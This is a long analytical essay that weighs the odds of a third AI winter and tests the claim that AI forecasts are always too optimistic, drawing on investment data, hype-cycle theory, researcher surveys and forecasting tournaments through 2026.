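Relative to the economy, spending in the present AI boom is around a hundred times larger than in the expert systems boom of the 1980s. Companies spent $1 billion on expert systems in 1985, about 0.02% of US economic output. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at roughly $840 billion a year, or about 2.5% of output, though the two figures don't cover quite the same things. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that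 the buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. That would average 3.63% of US output a year, a larger share than past booms in railroads, highways or telecommunications took.

Most of this money is private, which changes who could end the boom. In 1987 a new head of DARPA's computing office who disliked expert systems could seriously damage AI research. Today no single official has that power over companies' budgets. But private investors expect a profit, and they may all lose confidence at once. Furman finds that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since the launch of ChatGPT, so the whole industry could be affected if investors changed their minds about a few firms.

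The leading developers also have substantial revenue. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic had two profitable quarters in a row while it prepared to go public. Karpf is a critic of the company, so he had no reason to flatter it, but two quarters is a short record for a business that depends on such large investments. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that AI model developers already account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output.

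AI is also used much more widely than it was in the 1980s. Expert systems mostly reached specialists inside large organizations, whereas anyone with a phone can use a language model. Carollo and colleagues report that adoption is growing quickly among both consumers and firms, but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all and its effect on productivity across the economy still appears small. This could be read as room to grow or as evidence that investors have paid for benefits that have not arrived.

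The present boom therefore resembles the last one much more in mood than in money or use. Because the technology now has revenue and many users, it is less likely to disappear if investors pull back. A financial crash is still possible, and given the scale of investment, it could be much larger than the one after 1987.

### The hype cycle

Many people who expect a third winter rely on the hype cycle. The research and advisory company Gartner has published this curve for various technologies since 1995, according to *More than the Hype* (Armour, 2017). After a new technology appears, the curve rises to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment", and then climbs more gently to a plateau of productive use. "Plateau" here does not mean a lasting slowdown in capability. Gartner presents the curve as a guide for clients deciding how early to adopt a technology,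 given how much risk they can accept.

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner’s hype cycle approach*, identify two theories behind the hype cycle curve. One is that expectations rise sharply and then collapse. The other is the S-curve of technological progress, in which performance improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as the technology matures. A simple way to combine the theories is to add the two curves. In the invented example below, two technologies set off the same burst of excitement but mature at different speeds.

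| Year | Excitement | Maturity, slow technology | Total, slow | Maturity, fast technology | Total, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 11 |
| 8 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 12 | 12 |
| 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |

The slow technology goes through a peak and a trough, while the fast one never has a trough, because real performance replaces the excitement as it fades. Whether a trough appears depends on how quickly the technology improves. Forecasters have to learn that rate from something other than the curve, and once they know it they hardly need the curve.

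The record of actual technologies also gives Gartner's model little support. The Economist estimated in a 2024 article, "Artificial intelligence is losing hype", that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through excitement, then disappointment, then wide adoption. Many others spread without a trough, and about six in ten of those that fell into one never recovered. These estimates depend on which technologies people track, but they suggest that Gartner's curve describes a possible path but not the usual one.

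It is also hard to tell where a technology is on the curve. Gartner placed generative AI at the peak of inflated expectations in August 2023. Senator, writing about two years later, thought it was "just approaching the peak". If informed people can disagree by two years about when the peak occurs, the curve is a poor tool for predicting when the fall will come.

The hype cycle has only one trough, which creates another difficulty when it is applied to the whole history of AI. Menzies (2003), in *21st-Century AI*, used the curve to explain how attendance at AI conferences soared in the mid-1980s and the field then fell into a trough. If AI as a whole went through its trough after 1987, the model predicts a climb to productive use, with no further winter. To get a new trough, a forecaster has to treat generative AI as a separate technology with its own curve, but then the winters of earlier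 technologies are not part of the same series, and the new trough would not count as a third winter.

### Counting winters

Some forecasters would rather skip the explanation and use the frequency of past winters. The simplest model assumes that winters start at random, at a constant average rate. If n winters have started in the 70 years since the Dartmouth workshop, the chance that at least one more starts in the next ten years is:

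P = 1 − e^(−10n/70)

The answer depends almost entirely on what counts as a winter.

| What counts | Number since 1956 | Chance of another within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Only the winter after 1987 | 1 | 13% |
| The two winters of the standard chronology | 2 | 25% |
| Every setback on a widely read online list | 9 | 72% |

All three forecasters look at the same 70 years, but the most pessimistic estimate is more than five times the most optimistic, only because they group events differently.

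The 25% estimate is unreliable even if there have definitely been two winters, because two events are too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for that rate implies a ten-year chance of anywhere from about 3% to about 64%.

The 70 years should also exclude the winters themselves, because a new winter can't start while one is already under way. If the two winters lasted six years each, 58 years remain and the chance rises to 29%. If the second winter lasted until 2010, as Haigh argues, 41 years remain and the chance is 39%.

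A constant rate is hard to believe in any case, because both the chance of a collapse and its likely causes must have changed as AI went from a few laboratories with military grants to an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The rate may be higher now because so much money is at risk, or lower because so many people use the products, and the two earlier winters are too few and too long ago to show which.

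The nine setbacks are also far from independent. Five fall between 1966 and 1975: the ALPAC report, criticism of perceptrons, DARPA's disappointment with speech research, the British cuts and DARPA's wider cuts. The other four fall between 1987 and the 1990s. Many are parts of the same event. The Lighthill report, for example, prompted the American review that led DARPA to move money out of robotics. DARPA had also started Strategic Computing in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, so the troubles of those two programmes were connected.

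The dates on the list count against the 72% estimate. No entry begins after the early 1990s, but at a rate of nine setbacks in 70 years, the chance of going 34 years without one is about 1%. At a rate of only two winters in 70 years, the chance of a gap at least as long as the 39 years since 1987 is about 33%, so the current gap is unremarkable.

Finally, winters arrive at a constant rate in the model, so one can't be due. The time since the last winter doesn't change the chance of another, just as a long run of heads doesn't make tails more likely. A winter can be due only if the risk grows as a boom gets older. The standard chronology contains two completed booms, one of about 18 years and one of about seven, which are too few to show how the risk changes with age.

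### Predictions of a new winter since 2018

Another way to judge the argument is by the record of the people who have used it, but many of their predictions have no date. In May 2018 Filip Piekniewski, a machine learning researcher, argued in the essay "AI Winter Is Well On Its Way" that enthusiasm for deep learning was fading and that self-driving cars were exposing its limits. He compared the coming winter to a stock market crash, which is almost certain to happen at some point but impossible to time. Mitchell's 2021 forecast that the cycle would continue had no date either.

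Other warnings are conditional. In the abstract of his 2008 article, Hendler asks whether AI is headed for another winter and answers, "Not if we take action now." Toosi and colleagues discussed how to prevent one in December 2022, less than two weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Such warnings may be sensible advice, but they are almost impossible to score, because if no winter comes, the author can say that people took the advice.

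The roboticist Rodney Brooks made predictions that are easier to check. In January 2018 he predicted that by 2020 the popular press would be running stories saying that the era of deep learning was over. That forecast of press opinion was correct. In January 2019 MIT Technology Review analysed 16,625 research papers and suggested that the era might be ending. But the stories were wrong about deep learning, and GPT-3 appeared the following year. In January 2024 Brooks warned that another AI winter might be imminent.

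In August 2024 Marcus wrote that he had expected the generative AI bubble to collapse in 2025 but now thought it would do so within days or weeks. He was predicting a financial collapse. His separate doubts about scaling concerned capability, and the models of 2025 and 2026 have dispelled most of them.

| Forecast | What would fall | Time limit | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks, January 2018 | Mood, in the press | 2020 | Correct |
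| Piekniewski, May 2018 | Mood, then funding | None | Has not happened |
| Mitchell, 2021 | Funding and mood | None | No winter so far |
| Brooks, January 2024 | Funding | "Just around the corner" | Wrong so far |
| Marcus, August 2024 | Investment and share prices | Days or weeks | Wrong |

Funding did fall once in this period. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics, put private investment in AI at $91.9 billion in 2022, 27% less than in 2021. A forecast of a sharp drop that year would have been right, but hardly anyone calls 2022 a winter. ChatGPT appeared in November, investment recovered, and the drop turned out to be a minor interruption in a boom. If investment had kept falling, historians might now date the third winter from 2022.

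These failures are weaker evidence against the argument than they may seem. At a rate of two winters in 70 years, the chance of no new winter in the eight years after 2018 is about 80%, so the failures count little against a forecaster who gave a modest probability. They count much more heavily against Marcus's forecast of an imminent collapse, and against anyone who was certain a winter would come but couldn't say when.

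The list is also short and consists of well-known forecasters, who may have become well known because their predictions were dramatic, so we can't tell from it how people who predict winters perform in general. But forecasts of worse press coverage, lower investment and weaker technology, which are all called forecasts of a "winter", had very different results.

### A crash, a plateau and a chosen slowdown

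At least three futures could be called a "third AI winter". Share prices and investment could crash. Progress could plateau because researchers run out of ways to improve the systems. Or governments and laboratories could decide to slow down.

Share prices are a poor measure of what AI systems can do. On 23 July 2026, shares in all seven of the largest US technology companies fell, wiping out about $800 billion in combined value, according to 冯's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Investors were asking whether spending on technology was out of control. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had just reported much higher revenue but negative free cash flow, meaning it spent more cash than its business brought in. Less than three months later, OpenAI posted its 722 mathematics papers. A one-day fall is far from a crash, but it shows that share prices can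 drop while the technology improves.

Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how much the boom has added to the US economy. Data centre construction and equipment have raised output by only about 0.3%, because about three-quarters of the extra investment goes on imports. The stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%. Since the model is basically symmetric, the end of both booms would have roughly the opposite effect. It would take about half a percentage point off growth in the first year and a quarter point in the second, which would not amount to a recession.

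Furman stresses that this is only one model and asks whether its prediction is right. A crash could do more harm than the boom did good if frightened lenders also stopped financing other businesses. The loss of investment would hurt AI developers far more than the economy as a whole. Their existing data centres would keep working, but they would have to build fewer new ones and delay their largest training runs, so a deep crash could slow technical progress after a year or two.

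After a technical plateau, by contrast, investment might continue for some time, and businesses could keep finding uses for the models they already had. Furman told Yicai that even if current models never improved, people were using only a small part of what they could do. In the same article, Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, argued that the productivity figures showed no AI miracle. If Mihov is right and the benefits stay small, a plateau would probably lead to a crash, because investors have paid for much larger benefits.

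A slowdown that developers choose has a different cause from either of these. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on developers to improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer, and he expected that progress would "still seem fast" after the change. Someone who hears only that the head of a leading laboratory wants a slowdown could easily mistake this for an admission that the technology has stalled.

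*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation in November. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. The other two principles are a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and pacing the frontier of AI more generally. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

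Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic will also voluntarily delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on making later models more capable. The law that Amodei proposes would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's shares had dropped below their initial offer price of $83 the week before, but they rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement. Many things can move a share price in one morning, but investors evidently did not treat a voluntary slowdown as the start of a winter.

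The effect on a forecast depends on the length of the wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate and assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from extremely capable AI. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days to 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter, because people and older models could continue the research during each wait.

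Lifland (2026) goes much further in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, arguing for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown. He thinks that making the risks very small would take many years. A slowdown that long would show in every measure of capability and could look just like a technical plateau on a chart. But it would end when the rules changed, and progress might then be unusually fast, because chips would have kept improving and researchers would have untested ideas to try.

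| | Market crash | Technical plateau | Chosen slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens first | Share prices and investment fall | New models stop improving much | Developers delay training or use of new models |
| What could continue | Research and everyday use | Investment and adoption, for a time | Investment, adoption and safety research |
| Closest precedent | The Lisp machine market after 1987 | Older image recognition methods in 2012 | None on a similar scale |
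| What would end it | Renewed confidence among investors | A new method | A new decision |

One future could lead to another. Senator describes a case in which companies deploy AI carelessly, a disaster follows, and governments respond with sweeping regulation while funding dries up. This would combine a crash with an imposed slowdown, even though the technology could still improve.

The best-documented winter, the one after 1987, most resembled a market crash followed by cuts to basic research. Speech recognition and neural networks improved throughout it. Judging by that precedent, a third winter would be mainly a financial event, and there is no reason to expect progress to stop.

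Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of a market crash in the next ten years, a 10% chance of a technical plateau and a 25% chance of a substantial chosen slowdown. If the three were independent, the chance of at least one would be 53%. Because a plateau could cause a crash, the figure would probably be somewhat lower. Counting any of these as a third AI winter, the forecaster could announce that one is more likely than not while being 90% confident that there will be no plateau. A government that heard only the announcement might stop preparing for more capable systems, although the forecaster thinks they are very likely to arrive.

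## The argument that AI forecasts are always too optimistic

Unlike those who expect a winter or a plateau, some people accept that AI progress will continue but distrust expert forecasts of its speed. They argue that researchers have always expected human-level AI far too early, that this bias persists, and that we should therefore push today's forecasts later, perhaps by decades.

This argument treats the optimism of the 1950s and 1960s, the expert systems boom and the present boom as three instances of the same mistake. Muehlhauser (2016) tested that view for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that wanted to know how far to trust AI forecasts. Muehlhauser read several histories of the field and looked up the original text of many famous predictions. He found that the hype was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers have often exaggerated it.

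### What early researchers predicted

Some early forecasts were too optimistic. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. It took 40 years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a "really useful artificial brain" would take about 20 years, with a range of 13 to 30. In 1962 he predicted an explosion of machine intelligence in 1978, and by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years. Good didn't describe quite the same machine each time, but his central date moved about 15 years later in 11 years. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

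The two most quoted predictions are less clear. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". He was discussing how people and machines would divide up work, and he expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI.

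Even in context, Simon was wrong about 1980, because he introduced his sentence as a claim about what would be technologically possible. But he wasn't predicting a world without human workers, though people who quote the sentence alone may assume he was. Comparative advantage depends on relative productivity, so people could keep some jobs even if machines were able to do all of them.

Minsky may never have made the other famous prediction credited to him. In a 1970 Life magazine article about Shakey, the mobile robot at SRI, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that it described demonstrations Darrach never saw. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called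 Alan Turing "Ronald".

Minsky later recalled agreeing with McCarthy, who thought an intelligent system might take between four and four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981, so we don't know whether he believed it in 1970. The quotation is still poor evidence of what AI researchers expected, because Minsky denied it and the article it appeared in was full of errors.

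Other experts at the time were more cautious. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant in the Dartmouth workshop, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a 1961 panel, McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that his picture of computing was almost completely false. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted". In 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long critique of the methods then in use. Muehlhauser considers the critique largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons.

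With hindsight, Muehlhauser guesses that someone who spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject in those years, mostly talking to optimists, might well have believed them. Someone who spent more than 40 hours, he thinks, would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce.

### The 1972 survey and the quiet decades

A 1972 survey that Michie reported in 1973 is the best evidence of what a wider group of researchers thought. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence estimated when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level.

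| Expected wait | Share of answers | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | By 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992 to 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 |

If the middle group's answers were spread evenly, the median date was about 2014. That was too early, but much further off than three to eight years, and the largest group of respondents has not been proved wrong yet. But the survey came at the end of the optimistic period, so it can't show what the same people would have answered in 1960. Nobody recorded how confident the respondents were, and Muehlhauser knows of no similar survey until 2005.

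The enthusiasm of the expert systems boom was different because investors and companies hoped for useful programs in narrow fields. Few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The collected forecasts include only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two from Moravec and one from the AI researcher David Waltz. All three extrapolated growth in computing power to the point where it might match the brain, and had little to do with expert systems.

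Even the excited press coverage included some caution. A 1982 article in Fortune opened with the question of whether researchers were on the threshold of a breakthrough, but ended with a warning that many more years of work lay ahead. Senior researchers were worried enough about inflated expectations to hold the 1984 panel on the subject.

The boom's failures therefore concerned products and government programmes. They are relevant to a forecast of AI companies' profits, but they aren't a second round of failed predictions of human-level AI. The argument has to rely mostly on predictions that a few prominent people made between 1956 and the early 1970s.

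### Why old forecasts are weak evidence

Muehlhauser also examined 65 individual forecasts that other researchers had used to look for patterns. Of these, 46 came from three groups: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012.

How the collection was made explains some of this. It was assembled by contractors working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk. MIRI had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of the 1990s futurists had co-founded MIRI. Contractors with different contacts might have found quite different forecasts. Most early AI papers gave no date, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it.

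Old forecasts are often hard to score even when someone finds them. An Open Philanthropy review of long-range forecasting cites a 1964 prediction of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. It is unclear whether a program that could only pass intelligence tests would count. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, and they had little incentive to be careful because nobody had planned to check the results.

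A more basic problem with the argument is that until human-level AI arrives, nobody can show that a forecast of its arrival was too late. A forecast of 1980 has already proved too early, but a forecast of 2100 can't be judged yet. The forecasts that can be judged so far were therefore all bound to be too early, however good or bad forecasters were on average. Their failure doesn't show that AI forecasts in general are too optimistic.

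*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2014 study by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as evidence that forecasters tend to place human-level AI roughly 15 to 25 years in the future, whatever the current year. Since the evidence again consists of published forecasts, it may have the same biases as Muehlhauser's 65. If the pattern is real, it would justify ignoring such forecasts but not moving them later. The table shows how the forecasts of someone who always says 20 years would turn out if human-level AI arrived in 2040.

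| Year of forecast | Predicted date | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1980 | 60 years too early |
| 1980 | 2000 | 40 years too early |
| 2000 | 2020 | 20 years too early |
| 2020 | 2040 | None |
| 2030 | 2050 | 10 years too late |

The forecaster's habit stays the same, but the forecasts become less over-optimistic and eventually too pessimistic. Adding 40 years to the 2020 forecast to correct for the 1980 error would make a correct forecast 40 years too late.

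### Surveys of AI researchers since 2016

More recent forecasts are easier to test because they cover shorter periods and name specific achievements. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts surveyed 352 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. They estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel.

Scott Alexander graded the answers about seven years later in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Six milestones had arrived earlier than the median forecast and six were late. The researchers' 90% ranges clearly failed only for the video game Angry Birds, which they had expected AI to master by then. A 2023 essay in *Planned Obsolescence*, by Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper, adds that language and programming had moved faster than researchers expected, while games and robotics had moved more slowly.

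Forecasts of human-level AI from the same survey were much less reliable. When Grace asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the median answer was 2061. When she asked the same question about every occupation, the median was 2138. Since the change in wording moved the median by 77 years, it is hard to establish a bias of 10 or 20 years in either direction.

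Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same milestones. By Alexander's grading, nine arrived earlier than the median forecast and none arrived later. Eight of the nine fell outside the researchers' 90% range. Some had happened before the survey began. For example, the program Pluribus beat top poker players in 2019, but the median respondent expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more about three months after the survey closed, though the researchers had expected those to take four to ten years.

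Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years away that sounds reasonable, a habit that would look accurate in 2016 and foolish in 2022. In the six years between the two surveys, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later. That is halfway between no change, which would be expected if respondents kept to the same date, and six years, which would be expected if they kept to the same number of years away.

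The median forecast for human-level AI moved from 2061 in the first survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 24, so researchers were not simply repeating the same number of years. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting* points out that nobody yet knows whether they were responding to progress or had drifted into the traditional prediction of 15 to 25 years.

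The 2016 survey also looks less accurate now than it did in 2023. Its median date for AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was 2066, and AI systems had done so by 2026. The median date in the 2022 survey was 2037, which was still 11 years too late.

The median forecast in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers was also wrong. It was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to the prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The Riemann hypothesis, another prize problem, was solved two months later.

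### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments offer a useful comparison because AI researchers are not trained forecasters. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions into one. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. If the forecasts were unbiased, results should have landed in the upper half of the predicted range about as often as in the lower half.

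Overall, the forecasters' errors balanced out. They underestimated scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do, but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as technology companies' share prices, though that error could have been due to chance.

Prieto doubts that all the measures were relevant. One measured the computing power of the world's top supercomputers, many of which are little used for AI. The combined forecasts were also only slightly better than random guessing, so the tournament is better evidence against a uniform bias than for correcting forecasts by any exact amount.

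The clearest misses came from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran in mid-2021 with the forecasting company Hypermind. The participants were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. They predicted the best AI scores a year later on MATH, a set of school mathematics competition problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic and professional subjects.

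| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | about 7% | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |

Steinhardt's own expectations for MATH were even lower. He learned from the experience, and the 2023 MATH score came in slightly below his median forecast and the MMLU score slightly above it. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters in his follow-up contest underestimated progress again, and that experts underestimated it even more.

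The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had 169 participants, including superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* includes four results on AI capability, and the table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

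| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. Correcting for experts' enthusiasm about new technology would have improved the climate forecasts but made the AI forecasts worse.

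Both groups also predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost between $100 million and $180 million. Developers have already spent more than $1 billion on a single run. Cotra and Piper warned in 2023 that both groups were greatly underestimating this spending, and thought a training run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The claim that AI forecasts are always too optimistic was most likely to hold for forecasts made at the end of 2024, when many people thought that scaling had hit a wall. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of 421 people that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. The respondents came mainly through a newsletter and social media, and half of them expected human-level AI by 2030. If enthusiasts are habitually too optimistic, this group should have greatly overestimated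 progress.

The results below are from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The table gives both the old and new starting scores where OpenAI's o3 model raised the score while the survey was open.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
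| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts were close on mathematics, too low on two other benchmarks and too high on software. The largest error in money terms was in revenue, which respondents underestimated by almost half. An out-of-date starting figure in the survey caused part of that error. But the correct figure was about $6.4 billion, and tripling it, which was at the high end of what respondents expected, would have given only $19.2 billion.

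Some forecasts have been too optimistic. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming far more capable than people within three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace the scenario forecast. By July 2026 they had raised that estimate to about 75%. This error fits the argument, but at 75% of the expected pace, something forecast for three years away would still arrive in four.

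Well-known public claims have a worse record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five that have come due, and four failed, including predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site deliberately picks the most prominent predictions, so it is a poor guide to what forecasters as a group expected, though a fair one to what newspaper readers will remember. Todd found that company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

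The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that publishes predictions for the following year, has graded 69 of its own since 2018. It counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Many of the wrong ones had the right direction but the wrong date, including a 2023 forecast that someone would soon spend more than $1 billion training a single model. A one-year deadline makes such timing errors likely, so these results support a modest allowance for delay when forecasting specific business and political events.

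The forecasts for 2026 have mostly underestimated progress on technical measures. Todd joined a panel of experts in August 2025 and predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel, but the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026.

In April and May 2026, the same panel forecast the time horizon measured by METR, an AI evaluation organization. This is the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that an AI system completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, a model from Anthropic reached 3.1 hours.

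### How the direction of error changed

| Forecasts made | By whom | Subject | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–1970 | Simon, Good, Minsky | Chess and human-level AI | Too fast |
| 1972 | 67 computer scientists | Human-level AI | Median too fast; 42% not yet due |
| 2016 | 352 AI researchers | 32 milestones | Balanced by 2023; since then far too slow on mathematics |
| From 2019 | Metaculus | Benchmarks | Too slow |
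| From 2019 | Metaculus | Computing power and papers | Too fast |
| 2021 | Superforecasters | MATH and MMLU | Much too slow |
| 2022 | AI researchers | The same 32 milestones | Too slow |
| 2022 | Superforecasters and experts | Benchmarks and the Olympiad | Too slow |
| Late 2024 | AI researchers | A famous open problem | Much too slow |
| Late 2024 | 421 survey respondents | Benchmarks | Roughly right |
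| Late 2024 | 421 survey respondents | Revenue | Too slow |
| 2025 | *AI 2027* | Overall pace | Too fast by about a third |

AI forecasts have been too optimistic in some periods and too pessimistic in others, so a forecaster who wants to correct for past bias must first decide which period to use. For example, if someone in 2026 predicts human-level AI in 20 years, a sceptic might multiply the 20 years by the ratio of actual to predicted waits in earlier forecasts, but that ratio depends on the period chosen.

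| Record used | Predicted wait | Actual wait | Ratio | Corrected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon on chess, 1957 | 10 years | 40 years | 4 | 2106 |
| *AI 2027*, at 75% of its pace | 3 years | 4 years | 1.33 | 2053 |
| 2016 survey on new theorems | 50 years | 10 years | 0.2 | 2030 |

None of these corrections is sensible, since each applies a single record to a different question. But anyone who moves a forecast later because Simon was wrong in 1957 is making the correction in the first row, usually without writing down the number. A sceptic who prefers the older record needs a reason to think that it resembles the present more than the last five years do.

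Dylan Matthews, a former journalist, argues for a correction in the opposite direction in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026). He regrets dismissing worries about advanced AI in 2015 and favours trusting the people who took them seriously then. His argument has a similar weakness, because he chose the group after seeing that it had been right. He also mentions the Extropians, a group of futurists whose speculations went badly wrong, and some of the forecasters in Muehlhauser's collection belonged to the same circle.

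### Early scores and easy measures

Recent records have their own bias, because milestones that arrive early can be scored first. Suppose 100 milestones each have a calibrated median forecast of ten years and a 10% chance of arriving in the first two. After two years, about ten will have arrived, all of them early, and none can be late yet. Someone who scored only those ten would wrongly conclude that the forecasters were far too pessimistic.

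The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no milestone could have been late when Alexander graded the survey in 2023. Of the milestones not yet reached by then, only Angry Birds and the strategy game StarCraft had median dates before 2027.

The objection doesn't undermine the whole result. If the researchers' ranges had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones would ever have arrived before the date by which they were given a 10% chance of arriving, but eight did so within a year. The eight were not independent, since ChatGPT accounted for several of them, but respondents were also wrong about things that had already happened.

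Other scores avoid the problem because they have fixed deadlines. Steinhardt compared every forecast with the best result in June 2022, whether progress had been fast or slow, and the survey for 2025 worked the same way. Those two contests therefore deserve more weight than forecasts that people declare beaten before the deadline. The error was huge in 2021 and small in 2025, but neither contest shows that forecasters were too optimistic.

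A more serious objection is that doing well on a benchmark is a long way from human-level AI. Benchmark problems are clear, self-contained and easy to mark. Epoch AI points out that the tidy tasks in the 2025 survey's test of machine learning research have little in common with managing a research project across millions of lines of code. Forecasters could underestimate benchmark scores every year and still be too optimistic about when AI can do most people's jobs.

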